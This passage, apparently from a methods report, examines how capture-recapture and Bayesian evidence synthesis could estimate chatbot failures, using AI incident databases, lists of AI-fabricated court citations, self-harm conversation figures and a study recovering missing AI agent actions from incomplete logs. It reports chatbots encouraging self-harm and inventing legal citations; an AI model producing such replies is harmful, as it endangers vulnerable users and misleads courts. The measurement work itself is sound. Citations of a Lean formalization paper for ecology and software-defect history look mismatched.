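The full UK data show a different weakness. The log-linear method in the table starts with a model in which the lists are independent, and adds a dependence between two lists if the evidence for it passes a threshold. With the threshold at 0.02, a value that earlier researchers had used, the interval for the UK was about 10,000 to 15,000 potential victims. Binette and Steorts found that making the threshold very slightly stricter widened the interval to between 10,000 and 30,000, even though a stricter threshold should favour simpler models and so narrow the interval. This happened because the interval is calculated by repeating the analysis on resampled versions of the data,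 and near some thresholds small changes in the data result in very different models. Binette and Steorts recommend that researchers report results for a range of thresholds unless they have a good reason to prefer one.

Silverman re-examined his own estimate of the number of potential victims and found that a single list could double it. Averaging over many patterns of dependence between lists, he got a median of 23,000 with reports from the general public and 11,400 without them. Some of those reports lacked the detail needed to match them reliably with other lists. In data from the Netherlands, merging the two smallest of six lists raised the stepwise estimate from 60,300 to 146,000 but lowered the latent-class estimate from 150,300 to 49,100.

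In response, Silverman developed a method that keeps the dependences between lists small unless there is clear evidence for them. His estimate was about 12,300 potential victims in the UK, with an interval of 11,000 to 14,000, and it changed much less when he varied the method's settings. A stable estimate is easier to defend, but it can still be wrong by a large factor if every list misses the same kind of victim.

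The overlap between lists helps explain why the slavery estimates are much less stable than the one for Kosovo. In Kosovo, 27% of the recorded people were on more than one list, compared with 8% in the UK and 5% in the Netherlands. When few people are on more than one list, a handful of matches determines how much dependence between lists a model allows, and therefore the estimated total.

### The dispute over the method

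Objections to capture-recapture are nearly two centuries old. According to Binette and Steorts, the statistician Adolphe Quetelet proposed a version of it as a more efficient way to take a census, but gave up the idea after de Keverberg questioned its assumptions.

Richard Cormack helped to build the method and was also one of its sharpest modern critics. Silverman and others use a basic log-linear model that Silverman credits to Cormack. In 1999, Cormack wrote that many epidemiological studies gave estimates "not scientifically justified by the underlying data". Ernest Hook and Ronald Regal, two leading users of the method, defended it in an exchange that continued into 2000. An almost identical argument began in 2019, when Whitehead and colleagues criticised the modern-slavery estimates and researchers who had worked on some of the main studies replied.

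According to Binette and Steorts, both disputes were about whether the assumptions are sound, the procedures robust, and the estimates accurate. Cormack's side has the stronger argument about assumptions, since no set of lists can justify the assumption that links recorded cases to unrecorded ones. The slavery data also support the critics on robustness. Kosovo and Gaza support the defenders on accuracy, because in both places the official or documented count was far too low and capture-recapture came much closer to the later evidence.

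Hook and Regal also devised the test that Binette and Steorts applied to the slavery lists. Researchers can use it to discard a method that fails on populations of known size, but it doesn't resolve the objection about assumptions.

Jewell and colleagues take a position between the two sides. They recommend that analysts compute an estimate from every pair of lists, and explain how dependence might have distorted each one, before fitting anything more complicated. Like Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues, they prefer to start from assumptions that people can easily judge. When the assumptions are too weak to support an estimate, they would instead publish a lower limit and perhaps an upper one. A war-crimes prosecutor, for instance, may need only a well-documented minimum.

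They also point out that some deaths would never appear on any list, no matter how many organisations collected names. However good the lists and the model are, capture-recapture can estimate only the deaths that a list could have recorded but missed by chance.

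## Can capture-recapture be used on chatbot failures?

Capture-recapture could probably estimate how many people have suffered severe, visible harm involving a chatbot if we had better lists than exist today. It can't estimate how often chatbots make ordinary mistakes, because hardly any of them could get onto a list. The incident databases are the main candidates for lists, since most of their entries describe a particular event that another source might also describe.

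### Two databases with different rules

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor both collect news articles and group them by incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the rules for the first, and the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the second works. The sizes in the table are counts from Mengesha and colleagues (2026).

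| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| What qualifies | An alleged harm or near harm that implicates an AI system | Harm that an AI system led to, directly or indirectly; harm that could plausibly follow is a "hazard" |
| How entries arrive | People submit sources and editors review them | Software clusters news articles and language models pick out the incidents |
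| A lawsuit months after the event | Editors add it to the existing record | It probably becomes a new record |
| Overlapping records | A campaign and one event within it can each have a record | Duplicates are common |

The definitions differ most over near misses. If a bank employee stops someone from sending money to a scammer who has cloned a relative's voice, the event counts as an incident in the Incident Database. Under the OECD's definitions, it looks more like a hazard, because the harm never happened. An analyst who compared only incidents would find no match for it, and unmatched cases raise the estimate. In the invented example with 60 cases on list A, 40 on list B and 12 on both, suppose that 15 of A's cases are near misses that B's rules exclude. The estimate is 200 cases with those near misses included and 150 (45 × 40 / 12) without them.

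Many of the OECD monitor's duplicates arise because it adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. The monitor compares each new event with the ten most similar existing ones, and a language model decides whether to merge them, which should catch some duplicates. But families often sue over a chatbot's role in a death months afterwards, so one death can easily produce several records.

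### What a search for self-harm cases found

Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for cases in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two full matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025 in the AI Incident Database. Both 2024 matches were individual suicides, but only six of the 2025 matches were individual cases. Of the other six, three were reports of safety tests in which researchers got a chatbot to give harmful replies, and three were composite stories about a general pattern.

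The OECD monitor returned 8 full matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed composite stories and duplicates, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. This cleaning removed 96% of the 2025 matches.

The published counts don't show how many of the monitor's three cases from 2025 are among the Incident Database's six. That number, which could be anything from zero to three, determines the estimate:

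| Cases in both databases | Different cases recorded | Two-list estimate (6 × 3 / overlap) | Chapman's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 18 | 13 |
| 0 | 9 | None | 27 |

A single doubtful match can therefore double the estimate. Using the uncleaned counts would distort it far more. If all three of the monitor's cases are also in the Incident Database, the cleaned lists give an estimated total of six, while the raw lists with the same three matches give 12 × 77 / 3, or 308.

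### Composite stories and shared news

One composite record in the Incident Database concerns OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. It covers about a million people and identifies none of them. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model estimate the number of harms behind each record. The estimates for the 12 matches for 2025 totaled between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, almost all from two composite records.

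Composite records can push a capture-recapture estimate in either direction. If both databases have an entry on the same OpenAI statement, matching software will link them, which increases the overlap even though the databases share no individual case. If only one database has such an entry, it adds to that list's total and can never match anything. Ecologists have the same problem when they identify animals from genetic samples. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), errors in reading the samples create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again, so the population estimate is too high.

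After the composite stories are removed, the remaining entries still have to be matched across databases. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, compared the AI Incident Database with a third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, as both stood in 2024. Only six data fields were compatible: an identification number, the title, a description, the date, and the AI system's developer and deployer. Each database assigns its own identification numbers, so they can't be used to match entries. The developer and deployer don't narrow the search much, because a handful of companies run the popular chatbots. Matching therefore depends on the date, title and description, and the text often doesn't name anyone. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to leave out a private person's name when it isn't needed to understand the harm. This protects victims but makes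 it harder to recognise the same person in two databases.

Even with perfect matching, the lists wouldn't be independent. Agarwal and Nene found that the AIAAIC had itself submitted 25 of the 657 incidents then in the AI Incident Database. Such referrals lower the estimate. If the Incident Database's 657 incidents and the AIAAIC's 905 had 200 in common, for example, the two-list estimate would be about 2,970. Taking the 25 referred incidents off the Incident Database's list would raise the estimate to about 3,270. Outsiders can't make the same correction for referrals in the other direction, because the AIAAIC doesn't publish who contributes its entries.

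Shared news coverage is a bigger problem than referral. Mengesha and colleagues think that the Incident Database and the OECD monitor draw on largely the same sources. Suppose that chatbots cause 1,000 harms, newspapers cover 100 of them, and each database independently records 60 of those 100. About 36 harms will then be in both databases, and the estimate is 60 × 60 / 36 = 100. This is the number of harms the newspapers covered, and the other 900 don't affect it.

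### Errors that happen again and again

Capture-recapture suits killings partly because a person dies only once. HRDAG is much more cautious about using it for non-lethal violations, because the same person can suffer them repeatedly. If one list records that soldiers beat a man in March and another that they beat him that spring, nobody can be sure whether the two entries describe the same beating. People also report such violations less often and less consistently than killings. HRDAG thinks it may be possible, at best, to estimate how many people were victims, but very difficult to estimate how many violations each suffered.

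Chatbot failures can recur, sometimes hundreds of times in one conversation. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 people 20 harmful replies each, or 2,000 in total. Newspapers cover 30 of these people and lawsuits independently cover 20, so about six appear in both. Counting people rather than replies gives 30 × 20 / 6 = 100, the correct number of people.

Counting replies is less reliable. If each article and each lawsuit quotes two of the person's 20 replies, the newspapers contain 60 replies and the lawsuits 40. If reporters and lawyers chose replies at random, about 1.2 would match on average, and 60 × 40 / 1.2 would give the correct total of 2,000. But both look for the most shocking replies. If they always choose the same two for each person, 12 replies match and the estimate is 60 × 40 / 12 = 200, a tenth of the true number.

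Errors also recur across users. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) points out that when a chatbot has millions of users, even a small chance of a made-up answer can affect thousands of them. If two sources each report that a chatbot recommended the same wrong dose to an unnamed patient, the reports may be about one patient or two. Counting two patients as one lowers the estimate.

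In the Incident Database, a "variant" is a separate event that involves the same AI system as a known incident and has similar causes and harm. Editors can file an event as a variant, or give it its own incident record if grouping would hide something important. The number of incident records therefore depends partly on these decisions, and an analyst would have to undo the grouping before comparing the database with another list.

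### Failures that never become news

The Incident Database's rules exclude the most common chatbot failures. Atherton and McGregor class a wrong answer that nobody relied on as a product error or a general "issue", and they also exclude errors that stay inside testing or private drafts. These rules make sense for a database of harms, but they leave most of a chatbot's mistakes with no chance of being recorded there.

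A very small chance of being recorded has nearly the same effect as none. Suppose that there are 1,000 severe failures, and that each has a 5% chance of getting onto list A and a 4% chance of getting onto list B. There are also a million minor failures, each with a one-in-a-million chance of getting onto either list:

| | Failures | Expected on A | Expected on B | Expected on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
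| Severe | 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 2 |
| Minor | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.000001 |
| Total | 1,001,000 | 51 | 41 | 2 |

The two-list estimate is 51 × 41 / 2, or about 1,050, which is close to the number of severe failures and about a thousandth of the total. Estimating the minor failures separately wouldn't help, because the lists would almost certainly have none in common, so the formula would divide by zero.

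The self-harm search seems to be a real example. The overlap between the two databases could support an estimate of a few dozen cases at most, while Mengesha and colleagues use company figures to estimate that chatbots failed in this way in millions of conversations. The two estimates are compatible because the databases mostly record deaths, injuries and lawsuits. Mengesha and colleagues note that a bad reply is unlikely to enter a database unless physical harm follows. Capture-recapture would estimate how many of these serious incidents the databases had missed.

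### Where people have used it on software and AI

Software engineers have used capture-recapture for decades to estimate how many defects remain in a program. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* traces this use to Eick and colleagues, who treated each inspector's findings as a separate list. They tried it on 13 reviews of planned software features, but nobody could check the estimates because the true number of defects was unknown.

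Theodoro mentions two recent uses of capture-recapture with language models. Daishiro Hirashima used it to estimate how complete a security audit by language models was. The audit searched for flaws in several ways, and the flaws found each way formed one list. Parit Kansal used several language models as graders to find wrong labels in a dataset, then estimated how many errors they had all missed. The intervals were valid but so wide that they were no more useful than a simple count of the errors found.

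An estimate of how many kinds of flaw a system has helps the people fixing it, but it can't be turned into a failure rate, because a flaw that spoils one conversation in ten counts the same as a flaw that spoils one in ten million.

Theodoro's own study counts individual actions that AI agents take. Theodoro used the overlap between incomplete logs to estimate how many actions were missing from every log, then checked the estimate against a complete ledger.

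In the main test, two programs replayed recorded agent sessions, with 316 to 353 actions in each run. For 15 to 45 seconds during each run, Theodoro shut down the two relays that carried log records. On average, 6.8% of a run's actions were then missing from every log. The estimate came from comparing a list of every action in either of the two activity logs with a list of every action that had left a trace in the final state of the system, such as a changed record or a sent message.

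The 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, or 97%. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, mostly calls made too late. If those counted as misses, the result would be 269 of 300, or 90%, which is too close to Theodoro's 90% target to show that the method met it. The runs also reused the same 216 sessions on one test system, so they are weaker evidence than 277 unrelated trials would be.

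Without the record of the final state, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was too low by 54 actions on average. Theodoro had shut down both relays together, so the two activity logs tended to lose the same actions. The final state helped because the shutdown didn't affect it. It showed 59.6% of the actions that both logs had lost and 60.4% of the others, so on average it was almost independent of the two logs combined.

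Theodoro's earlier tests used complete logs from which a simulation deleted records. When records matched exactly and disappeared one at a time, the intervals contained the true number about 95% of the time. The table shows how far that fell when a single condition changed:

| What changed | Intervals that contained the true number |
|---|---|
| Matching records by what the action did, in office tasks | 89% |
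| Matching records by what the action did, in infrastructure tasks | 40% |
| Duplicating 5% of the lines in all three logs | 9% |
| Giving all three logs of a session the same rate of loss | 19% |
| Losing records in blocks of 12 | 56% |
| Losing 20% more of the actions that leave no trace in the final state | 19% |

The intervals in the last row were barely wider than before, so an analyst looking only at the results would have had no warning. Theodoro therefore concludes that people must check the conditions by studying how the logs work.

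Incident databases are less suited to capture-recapture than these logs in nearly every way. Analysts have to match their records by description, the method that failed in the first two rows, and the entries include duplicates. When the press ignores a case, both databases miss it, much as the activity logs missed the same actions when the relays went down. Applying the method to chatbots would require a source like the record of the final state, one that finds cases without relying on the news.

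### Fabricated court citations

Court filings that cite non-existent cases come closest to meeting the requirements. Each filing has a known date and a case docket number, so a researcher can match it exactly across two lists. Several people have also compiled lists of these filings.

The best-known list of court cases involving AI-faked citations is by Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put it at an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) merged Charlotin's data with cases they had tracked themselves and found more than 1,000 filings. In Canada, a study in Law360 Canada searched published decisions for phrases judges use when they can't find a cited case, and found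 111 decisions between 2024 and 10 March 2026.

No published study seems to have used the overlap between such lists to estimate how many cases all of them missed. The calculation would take little extra work, because anyone who merges two lists already has to find the cases that appear in both. For example, if Charlotin's database had 90 Canadian decisions from the same period, and 60 of them were among the 111, the estimate would be about 167 decisions in total.

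The Stanford CIS analysis of lawyers involved in such cases can't be paired with Charlotin's database because it took its sample from that database. Every case in the sample would appear on both lists, so the formula would give an estimate of zero missed cases. The Canadian search is more promising because it started from the decisions themselves. It could still share a bias with Charlotin's list, since a decision that discusses AI at length is easier to find than one that mentions a missing case in a footnote. That would make the estimate too low.

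The two sources also use different units. Charlotin tracks decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on made-up material, while Liu and colleagues count filings. These don't always match one to one, because a filing can lead to several decisions and a decision can deal with several filings.

Even a perfect estimate from these lists would count only the fabrications that a judge noticed and wrote about. Charlotin acknowledges that the total number of fake citations in court filings must be larger. To include the unnoticed ones, researchers could draw a random sample of filings and check every citation, as the Atlanta cancer study did with medical records. Suppose they checked 20,000 filings and found 50 with fabricated citations, five of which were on an existing list of 1,000. The list would then cover about 10% of such filings, so there would be about 10,000 in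 total. This estimate would still be rough, since three matches instead of five would give nearly 17,000.

Even without capture-recapture, the random sample gives a rate of 50 in 20,000 filings, or 0.25%. The existing list would be most useful if nobody knew how many filings there were in total.

Checking 20,000 filings by hand would take a lot of work, and software can do only part of it. In tests by Liu and colleagues, an agent built on GPT-5 caught 84.4% of citation errors, but its combined score for accuracy and completeness implies that only about four in ten of its warnings were right. About a quarter of the citations in that test contained an error, far more than in ordinary filings, so a larger share of the warnings would probably be false in real use, and people would have to check each one.

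The result still wouldn't be a failure rate for a chatbot. Courts often don't establish where a fake citation came from. In 29 of the 111 Canadian decisions, the court reached no firm conclusion about whether AI was responsible. Even when a lawyer admits using a chatbot, the record may not name it. Users also delete some fabricated citations before filing.

The number of filings with fabricated citations also doesn't necessarily track the failure rate. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 legal drafting tasks. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were fabricated, compared with 1.23% from GPT-4o in mid-2024 and 6.57% from GPT-5.1. The number of these filings grew throughout, presumably because many more people were using chatbots to write them.

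### What a valid application would need

For harms to users' mental health, each case should be a person, so that someone who received several bad replies is counted only once. All the lists should cover the same country and period and use the same definition of harm. The organisations that keep the lists, such as support groups, law firms and clinics, also need a way to recognise a person who appears on more than one list without publishing names. They could convert names and birth dates into scrambled codes and compare the codes.

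At least one list should be compiled in a way that doesn't depend on publicity. A group of hospitals could ask a random sample of patients admitted with psychosis or after a suicide attempt about their chatbot use, and check how many of those harmed were already on a support group's list. For deaths, coroners could examine chat logs in a random sample of suicides. Each source should also record how it learned of a case, so that analysts can remove referrals. The lists also need to overlap substantially. With about 100 matches, the standard error of a two-list estimate is at most about 10% of the total, compared with about 20% in the invented example with 12 matches.

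The hospital study would estimate how many people had been admitted after harm involving a chatbot. It would miss anyone who never reached a hospital, and it wouldn't prove that the chatbot caused the harm, since some of these people would have become ill anyway. An estimate of 2,000 people in a country with 100 million chatbot users would mean 20 people admitted per million users over the study period. The failure rate per reply or per conversation would remain unknown, because one patient might have received a single dangerous answer and another thousands.

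## How can sources that share no cases be combined in one model?

Evidence synthesis can combine sources that share no cases. Capture-recapture works only when the same case can be identified in two sources, and few sources on chatbots identify individual cases. In evidence synthesis, the analyst writes an equation connecting each source's figure to the quantities of interest, then estimates them all together. An audit, a corpus and a survey can all inform one failure rate, even if no conversation appears in more than one of them. But the analyst has to state how biased each source could be, and with chatbot data those assumptions largely determine the width of the final range.

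### Undiagnosed HIV in the UK

People can carry HIV for years without symptoms, so a count of diagnoses misses many infections. De Angelis, Presanis and colleagues (2014), in *Estimation of HIV Burden through Bayesian Evidence Synthesis*, describe the model that became the official method for estimating HIV prevalence in the UK in 2005. The version they present covers people aged 15–44 in England and Wales in 2008, in 13 risk groups and three regions. For each group in each region, the model has three basic quantities:

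- ρ is the share of the population that belongs to the group.
- π is the share of the group that has HIV.
- δ is the share of those infected people who have a diagnosis.

Many of the sources measure combinations of these quantities rather than each one separately. In an invented example, a region has a million people, and a behaviour survey puts 2% of them, or 20,000, in one risk group. Anonymous blood tests at clinics find that 1.25% of the group have undiagnosed HIV, so π(1 − δ) = 1.25%. A national count finds 750 people in the group with diagnosed HIV, so πδ = 750 / 20,000 = 3.75%. Adding the two gives π = 5%, which neither the blood tests nor the count could give alone, and so δ = 3.75% / 5% = 75%.

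The count of diagnosed people might be wrong because some patients miss appointments, some clinics under-report and some people appear twice. The model therefore multiplies the expected count by 1 − ν, where ν is a bias parameter. If ν is 10%, the 750 recorded people represent 833 diagnosed ones, and π rises to 5.4%. The invented data don't determine ν, so the analyst has to give it a prior based on outside knowledge. De Angelis and colleagues write such corrections in the general form θ′ = θ + ε, where θ is the quantity of interest, θ′ is what the source measures, and ε is the bias.

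Some groups, such as heterosexual men, have hardly any data of their own. The sources contain much more about women, partly because of anonymous testing of pregnant women. The model fills the gap by assuming that men's odds of infection, divided by women's, are similar from region to region. Under the prior, only 5% of these ratios differ from the average by more than a factor of 1.3. De Angelis and colleagues acknowledge that without such priors the data could not have determined all the quantities.

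Health officials have used the method for two decades, so they evidently find it workable. Its accuracy is harder to judge because nobody can count undiagnosed infections directly.

### Hepatitis C in New York

The UK model uses priors to limit the size of its biases. Tan, Makela and colleagues (2018), in *A Bayesian Evidence Synthesis Approach to Estimate Disease Prevalence in Hard-To-Reach Populations*, took a different approach to hepatitis C in New York City. They combined ten sources, including household surveys, jail tests and clinic records, and split adults into current, former and non-injectors of drugs. For a biased source, they wrote:

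logit(rate in the source) = logit(true rate) + β

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. For rates of a few per cent or less, adding β to the logit is almost the same as multiplying the rate by a constant. Tan and colleagues let β take practically any value, so the data can determine β only if another source gives an unbiased figure for the same quantity.

They assumed that a household survey gave an unbiased estimate of infection among people who had never injected drugs, and that a drug-treatment programme did the same for people who had. Without the household survey or the treatment programme, the calculation failed to converge for several estimates, including overall prevalence. Removing any one of four sources that they treated as biased (two community health programmes, the jails and the sexual-health clinics) left the estimate of overall prevalence at 2.77% or 2.78%. A source whose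 bias is allowed to be any size can show how infection varies with age, but it adds almost no information about the overall level.

The estimate for all adults aged 20–59 was 2.78%, higher than the 2.2% from the household survey alone. Its 95% interval is narrow, but other versions of the model give quite different figures:

| Version of the model | Prevalence | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen version | 2.78% | 2.61–2.94% |
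| No source is biased | 2.76% | 2.62–2.89% |
| Sources are unbiased for non-injectors | 2.89% | 2.73–3.05% |
| Each source has the same bias for all injecting groups | 2.38% | 2.25–2.52% |
| National drug-use survey left out | 2.17% | 2.10–2.24% |

The first and last intervals don't overlap. When Tan and colleagues treated the national drug-use survey as biased instead of leaving it out, the estimated share of former injectors with hepatitis C fell from 58.5% to 30.5%. If infection among non-injectors stayed the same, overall prevalence would be about 2.0%. They preferred the version without the survey, partly because it fitted slightly better, and asked for more unbiased data to check it.

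Chatbots have no equivalent of the household survey. No public source gives a failure rate that an analyst could reasonably call unbiased, so the New York approach could never determine the rate. A chatbot model has to follow the UK example and limit the biases with priors.

### The independence that the method needs

Once each source has an equation, a Bayesian model combines them by multiplication:

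posterior ∝ prior × L(audit) × L(corpus) × L(survey)

Each L is a likelihood, the probability of that source's data for given values of the failure rate and the biases. Multiplying the likelihoods is valid only if the sources' errors are independent once those values are fixed. *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* (Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues, 2013) states the rule for models drawn as graphs, with arrows from causes to effects. Each quantity must be independent of everything that isn't downstream of it, once the quantities that point directly to it are known.

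The sources can be related. If a chatbot gets worse, failures will rise in both an audit and a corpus, and the model accounts for this because both depend on the true failure rate. But if the same strict AI grader labelled both sets of replies, its bias also raises both rates, so the model needs to include that bias in both equations. The remaining errors can then be independent, provided that the model isn't missing another common cause.

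This requirement is weaker than the one for two-list capture-recapture in one respect, because it allows a common cause as long as the model includes it. But someone has to think of that cause first, and then give its size a plausible range.

### An example with three sources

Suppose we want to know the share of ordinary conversations that contain a chatbot failure, and we have three sources, all with invented figures. An auditor sends the chatbot 1,000 prompts and finds 40 failures. Graders find 50 failures in a corpus of 10,000 conversations. In a survey of 1,000 people who each had 200 conversations, 30% noticed at least one failure.

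The survey counts people, so its figure needs converting. If every conversation has the same chance p of containing a noticed failure, independently of the others, then:

1 − (1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.30, so p = 1 − 0.70^(1/200) ≈ 0.18%

The conversion fails if failures are concentrated in a minority of users. If 70% of users never ask the kind of question that makes the chatbot fail, and the other 30% notice ten failures each, the survey result would be the same, but the rate of noticed failures would be 0.3 × 10 / 200 = 1.5%. The conversion also fails if the 200 conversations per person is only an average. If 90% of people had 20 conversations and 10% had 1,820, a survey result of 30% would imply a rate of about 1.2%. Either error can make the 0.18% estimate far too low. The estimate can't be much too high, because the rate would be 0.15% even if 30% of people noticed only one failure each.

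The next step is to say how far each figure could be from the truth. The audit is probably too high, because auditors choose hard prompts. Its range should be wide, because results depend so much on the prompts. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5, a model it released in November 2025, on three sets of conversations about suicide and self-harm. The model failed to respond appropriately to 1.4% of single messages with clear risk, 14% of longer simulated conversations, and 9% of real conversations that had begun with an older model. One chatbot and one topic therefore produced failure rates that differ by a factor of ten. For the invented sources, suppose the analyst settles on these ranges:

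| Source | Its figure | Assumed bias (95% range) | Implied true rate | Middle of that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | 4% | 2 to 50 times too high | 0.08–2% | 0.40% |
| Corpus | 0.5% | 3 times too low to 5 times too high | 0.10–1.5% | 0.39% |
| Survey | 0.18% | 1 to 20 times too low | 0.18–3.6% | 0.80% |

The calculation uses logarithms, so that an estimate ten times too high is as far from the truth as one ten times too low. On that scale, each bias follows a normal distribution, whose 95% range is 3.92 standard deviations wide. The standard deviation is ln(50/2) / 3.92, or 0.82, for the audit, 0.69 for the corpus and 0.76 for the survey. Sampling error adds little, with standard deviations of about 0.15, 0.14 and 0.06. Adding the variances gives total standard deviations of 0.84, 0.71 and 0.77.

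If the prior treats all failure rates as equally plausible on the log scale, the best estimate is a weighted average of the logarithms of the three middle values, with each source weighted in proportion to one over its variance. The audit gets 28% of the weight, the corpus 39% and the survey 33%. This gives a failure rate of about 0.5%, with a 95% range of 0.2% to 1.2%.

The sources would give a nearly identical range if they were much larger. This table shows what happens when one thing changes:

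| Change | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50% | 0.21–1.18% |
| The audit has 100,000 prompts and 4,000 failures | 0.50% | 0.21–1.17% |
| All three sources are unlimited in size | 0.49% | 0.21–1.16% |
| The corpus is at most 2 times too high or too low | 0.52% | 0.28–0.97% |
| The analyst ignores bias altogether | 0.28% | 0.26–0.31% |

Sending another 99,000 prompts removes almost all of the audit's sampling error, but the audit could still be anywhere from 2 to 50 times too high. Learning more about the corpus's bias helps far more, so an outsider with a limited budget should study how a corpus differs from ordinary use rather than collect a bigger one. Ignoring bias gives the narrowest and least believable range, which lies close to the survey's figure only because the survey has the smallest sampling error.

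### Where the bias ranges come from

The example depends heavily on the bias ranges, so analysts need a disciplined way to set them. Medical researchers have developed one for combining studies of uneven quality. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* models each study's result as the true value plus an external bias, an internal bias and sampling error. Internal bias comes from a lack of rigor in how a study was done, such as a grader's mistakes in a chatbot audit. External bias comes from studying something other than the question at hand, such as testing the chatbot on prompts unlike those that ordinary users write.

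In *Dietary energy density and adiposity*, for example, which pools studies of diet and body fat, five assessors with quantitative training judged the internal biases, and five with subject knowledge judged the external ones. They discussed each study without using numbers. Each assessor then independently wrote down a range for every bias, chosen so that they thought the bias was twice as likely to fall inside the range as outside it. A study that followed people for 18 months instead of two years might get a range of 0.9 to 1, meaning that its result was up to 10% too low. An assessor who thought that studies of adults had no relevance to children would give a range so wide that those studies got almost no weight.

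The probability attached to a range matters as much as its endpoints. The assessors gave 67% ranges. If the chatbot analyst's 95% ranges were really 67% ranges, each bias would have twice the standard deviation, and the final range would widen to between 0.09% and 2.8%. People who feel sure of a range may not have thought about which probability they mean.

*Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* averages the assessors' adjusted estimates to represent a typical assessor. It assumes log-normal distributions, as the chatbot example does, and found no difference in its own example when it used another shape for biases that act as multipliers. The shape of the distribution may therefore matter less than its width. However, nobody has validated any panel's judgement about chatbot sources. The medical assessors had study reports that described their methods, while an incident database or a company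 statement may give a panel much less information.

### When the biases are related

Averaging the sources narrowed the range because their errors partly cancelled out. That happens much less if the biases share a cause. Suppose that there are k sources, that each log bias has standard deviation τ, and that every pair has correlation ρ. (This ρ has nothing to do with the group shares in the HIV model.) The sum of the biases has k variances of τ² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρτ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of their average:

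τ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

We can read the formula as splitting each bias into a shared part with variance ρτ² and an individual part with variance (1 − ρ)τ². Averaging over more sources shrinks the individual parts but not the shared part.

The table shows the 95% factor when τ is 1. A factor of 4 means the true rate could be anywhere from a quarter of the estimate to four times the estimate.

| Number of sources | Independent biases | Correlation of 0.5 |
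|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| Unlimited | 1.0 | 4.0 |

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that dependent sources give only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, four sources are worth only 1.6 independent ones, and even an unlimited number is worth no more than two.

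In the three-source example, the audit and the corpus might share an AI grader. If that gave their biases a correlation of 0.5, and the weights stayed the same, the range would widen from 0.21%–1.2% to 0.18%–1.3%. If all three biases had that correlation with each other, the range would be 0.15%–1.7%. All three sources could share a bias if, for instance, they covered only English speakers but the target was the rate for everyone.

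Outsiders can rarely measure the correlations between sources' biases, because that would take many cases in which the true failure rate was known, and they don't have even one. They can list the causes of bias that the sources share, such as graders, languages and news coverage, and show how the result changes as the correlation rises. For chatbot sources, reporting only the result for a correlation of zero seems hard to defend.

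### Undesired replies in US self-harm conversations

The most ambitious published estimate of a chatbot failure combines sources in a chain. For their question about US users who seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues arrived at 2.4 million failures in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, out of about 4 million and 12 million conversations. The calculation multiplies and divides published figures:

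failures per week = ChatGPT's weekly users × US share ÷ ChatGPT's share of chatbot use × share of users at risk × share of undesired replies

In January 2024, ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users. About 18% of its users were American, and it had roughly 75% of the traffic to the main chatbots, so all chatbots together had about 34 million US users. If 0.15% of them had a relevant conversation each week, that is 51,000 conversations a week, or about 220,000 a month. With 60% of replies undesired, about 133,000 of these conversations failed that month.

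The links differ in how much they depend on OpenAI:

| Link | Value used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users | 140 million to about 850 million | Mostly OpenAI's own figures |
| Share of users in the US | About 18% | A statistics website's figure for ChatGPT |
| ChatGPT's share of chatbot use | About 75%, falling to about 60% | Web traffic measured by Similarweb |
| Users at risk in a given week | 0.15% | OpenAI's estimate from October 2025 |
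| Relevant conversations per user at risk | One a week | Assumption |
| Undesired replies | 60%, then 20%, then 8% | OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations |

Only the traffic figures clearly come from outside OpenAI and cover other chatbots too, so the chain doesn't provide several independent estimates of the failure rate. Dividing failures by conversations cancels out the user counts and the 0.15%, which leaves OpenAI's tests as the only evidence about the rate. For 2024, 2.4 million divided by 4 million is 60%, which is the test score. For 2025, the rate is 33%, an average of the three test scores weighted by how many people used chatbots while each score applied.

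OpenAI picked the conversations behind those scores for their difficulty, so the scores don't describe ordinary use. They also vary from test to test. OpenAI's August 2025 model gave undesired replies to 23% of the difficult self-harm conversations in its announcement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports two other self-harm tests, on which the same model failed 12.6% and 19.5% of the time. Later tests vary even more. In October 2025, OpenAI reported over 95% reliability in long, difficult conversations. In 2026, it announced that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%. If that means the share of safe responses grew by half, the earlier share on the new test was at most two-thirds.

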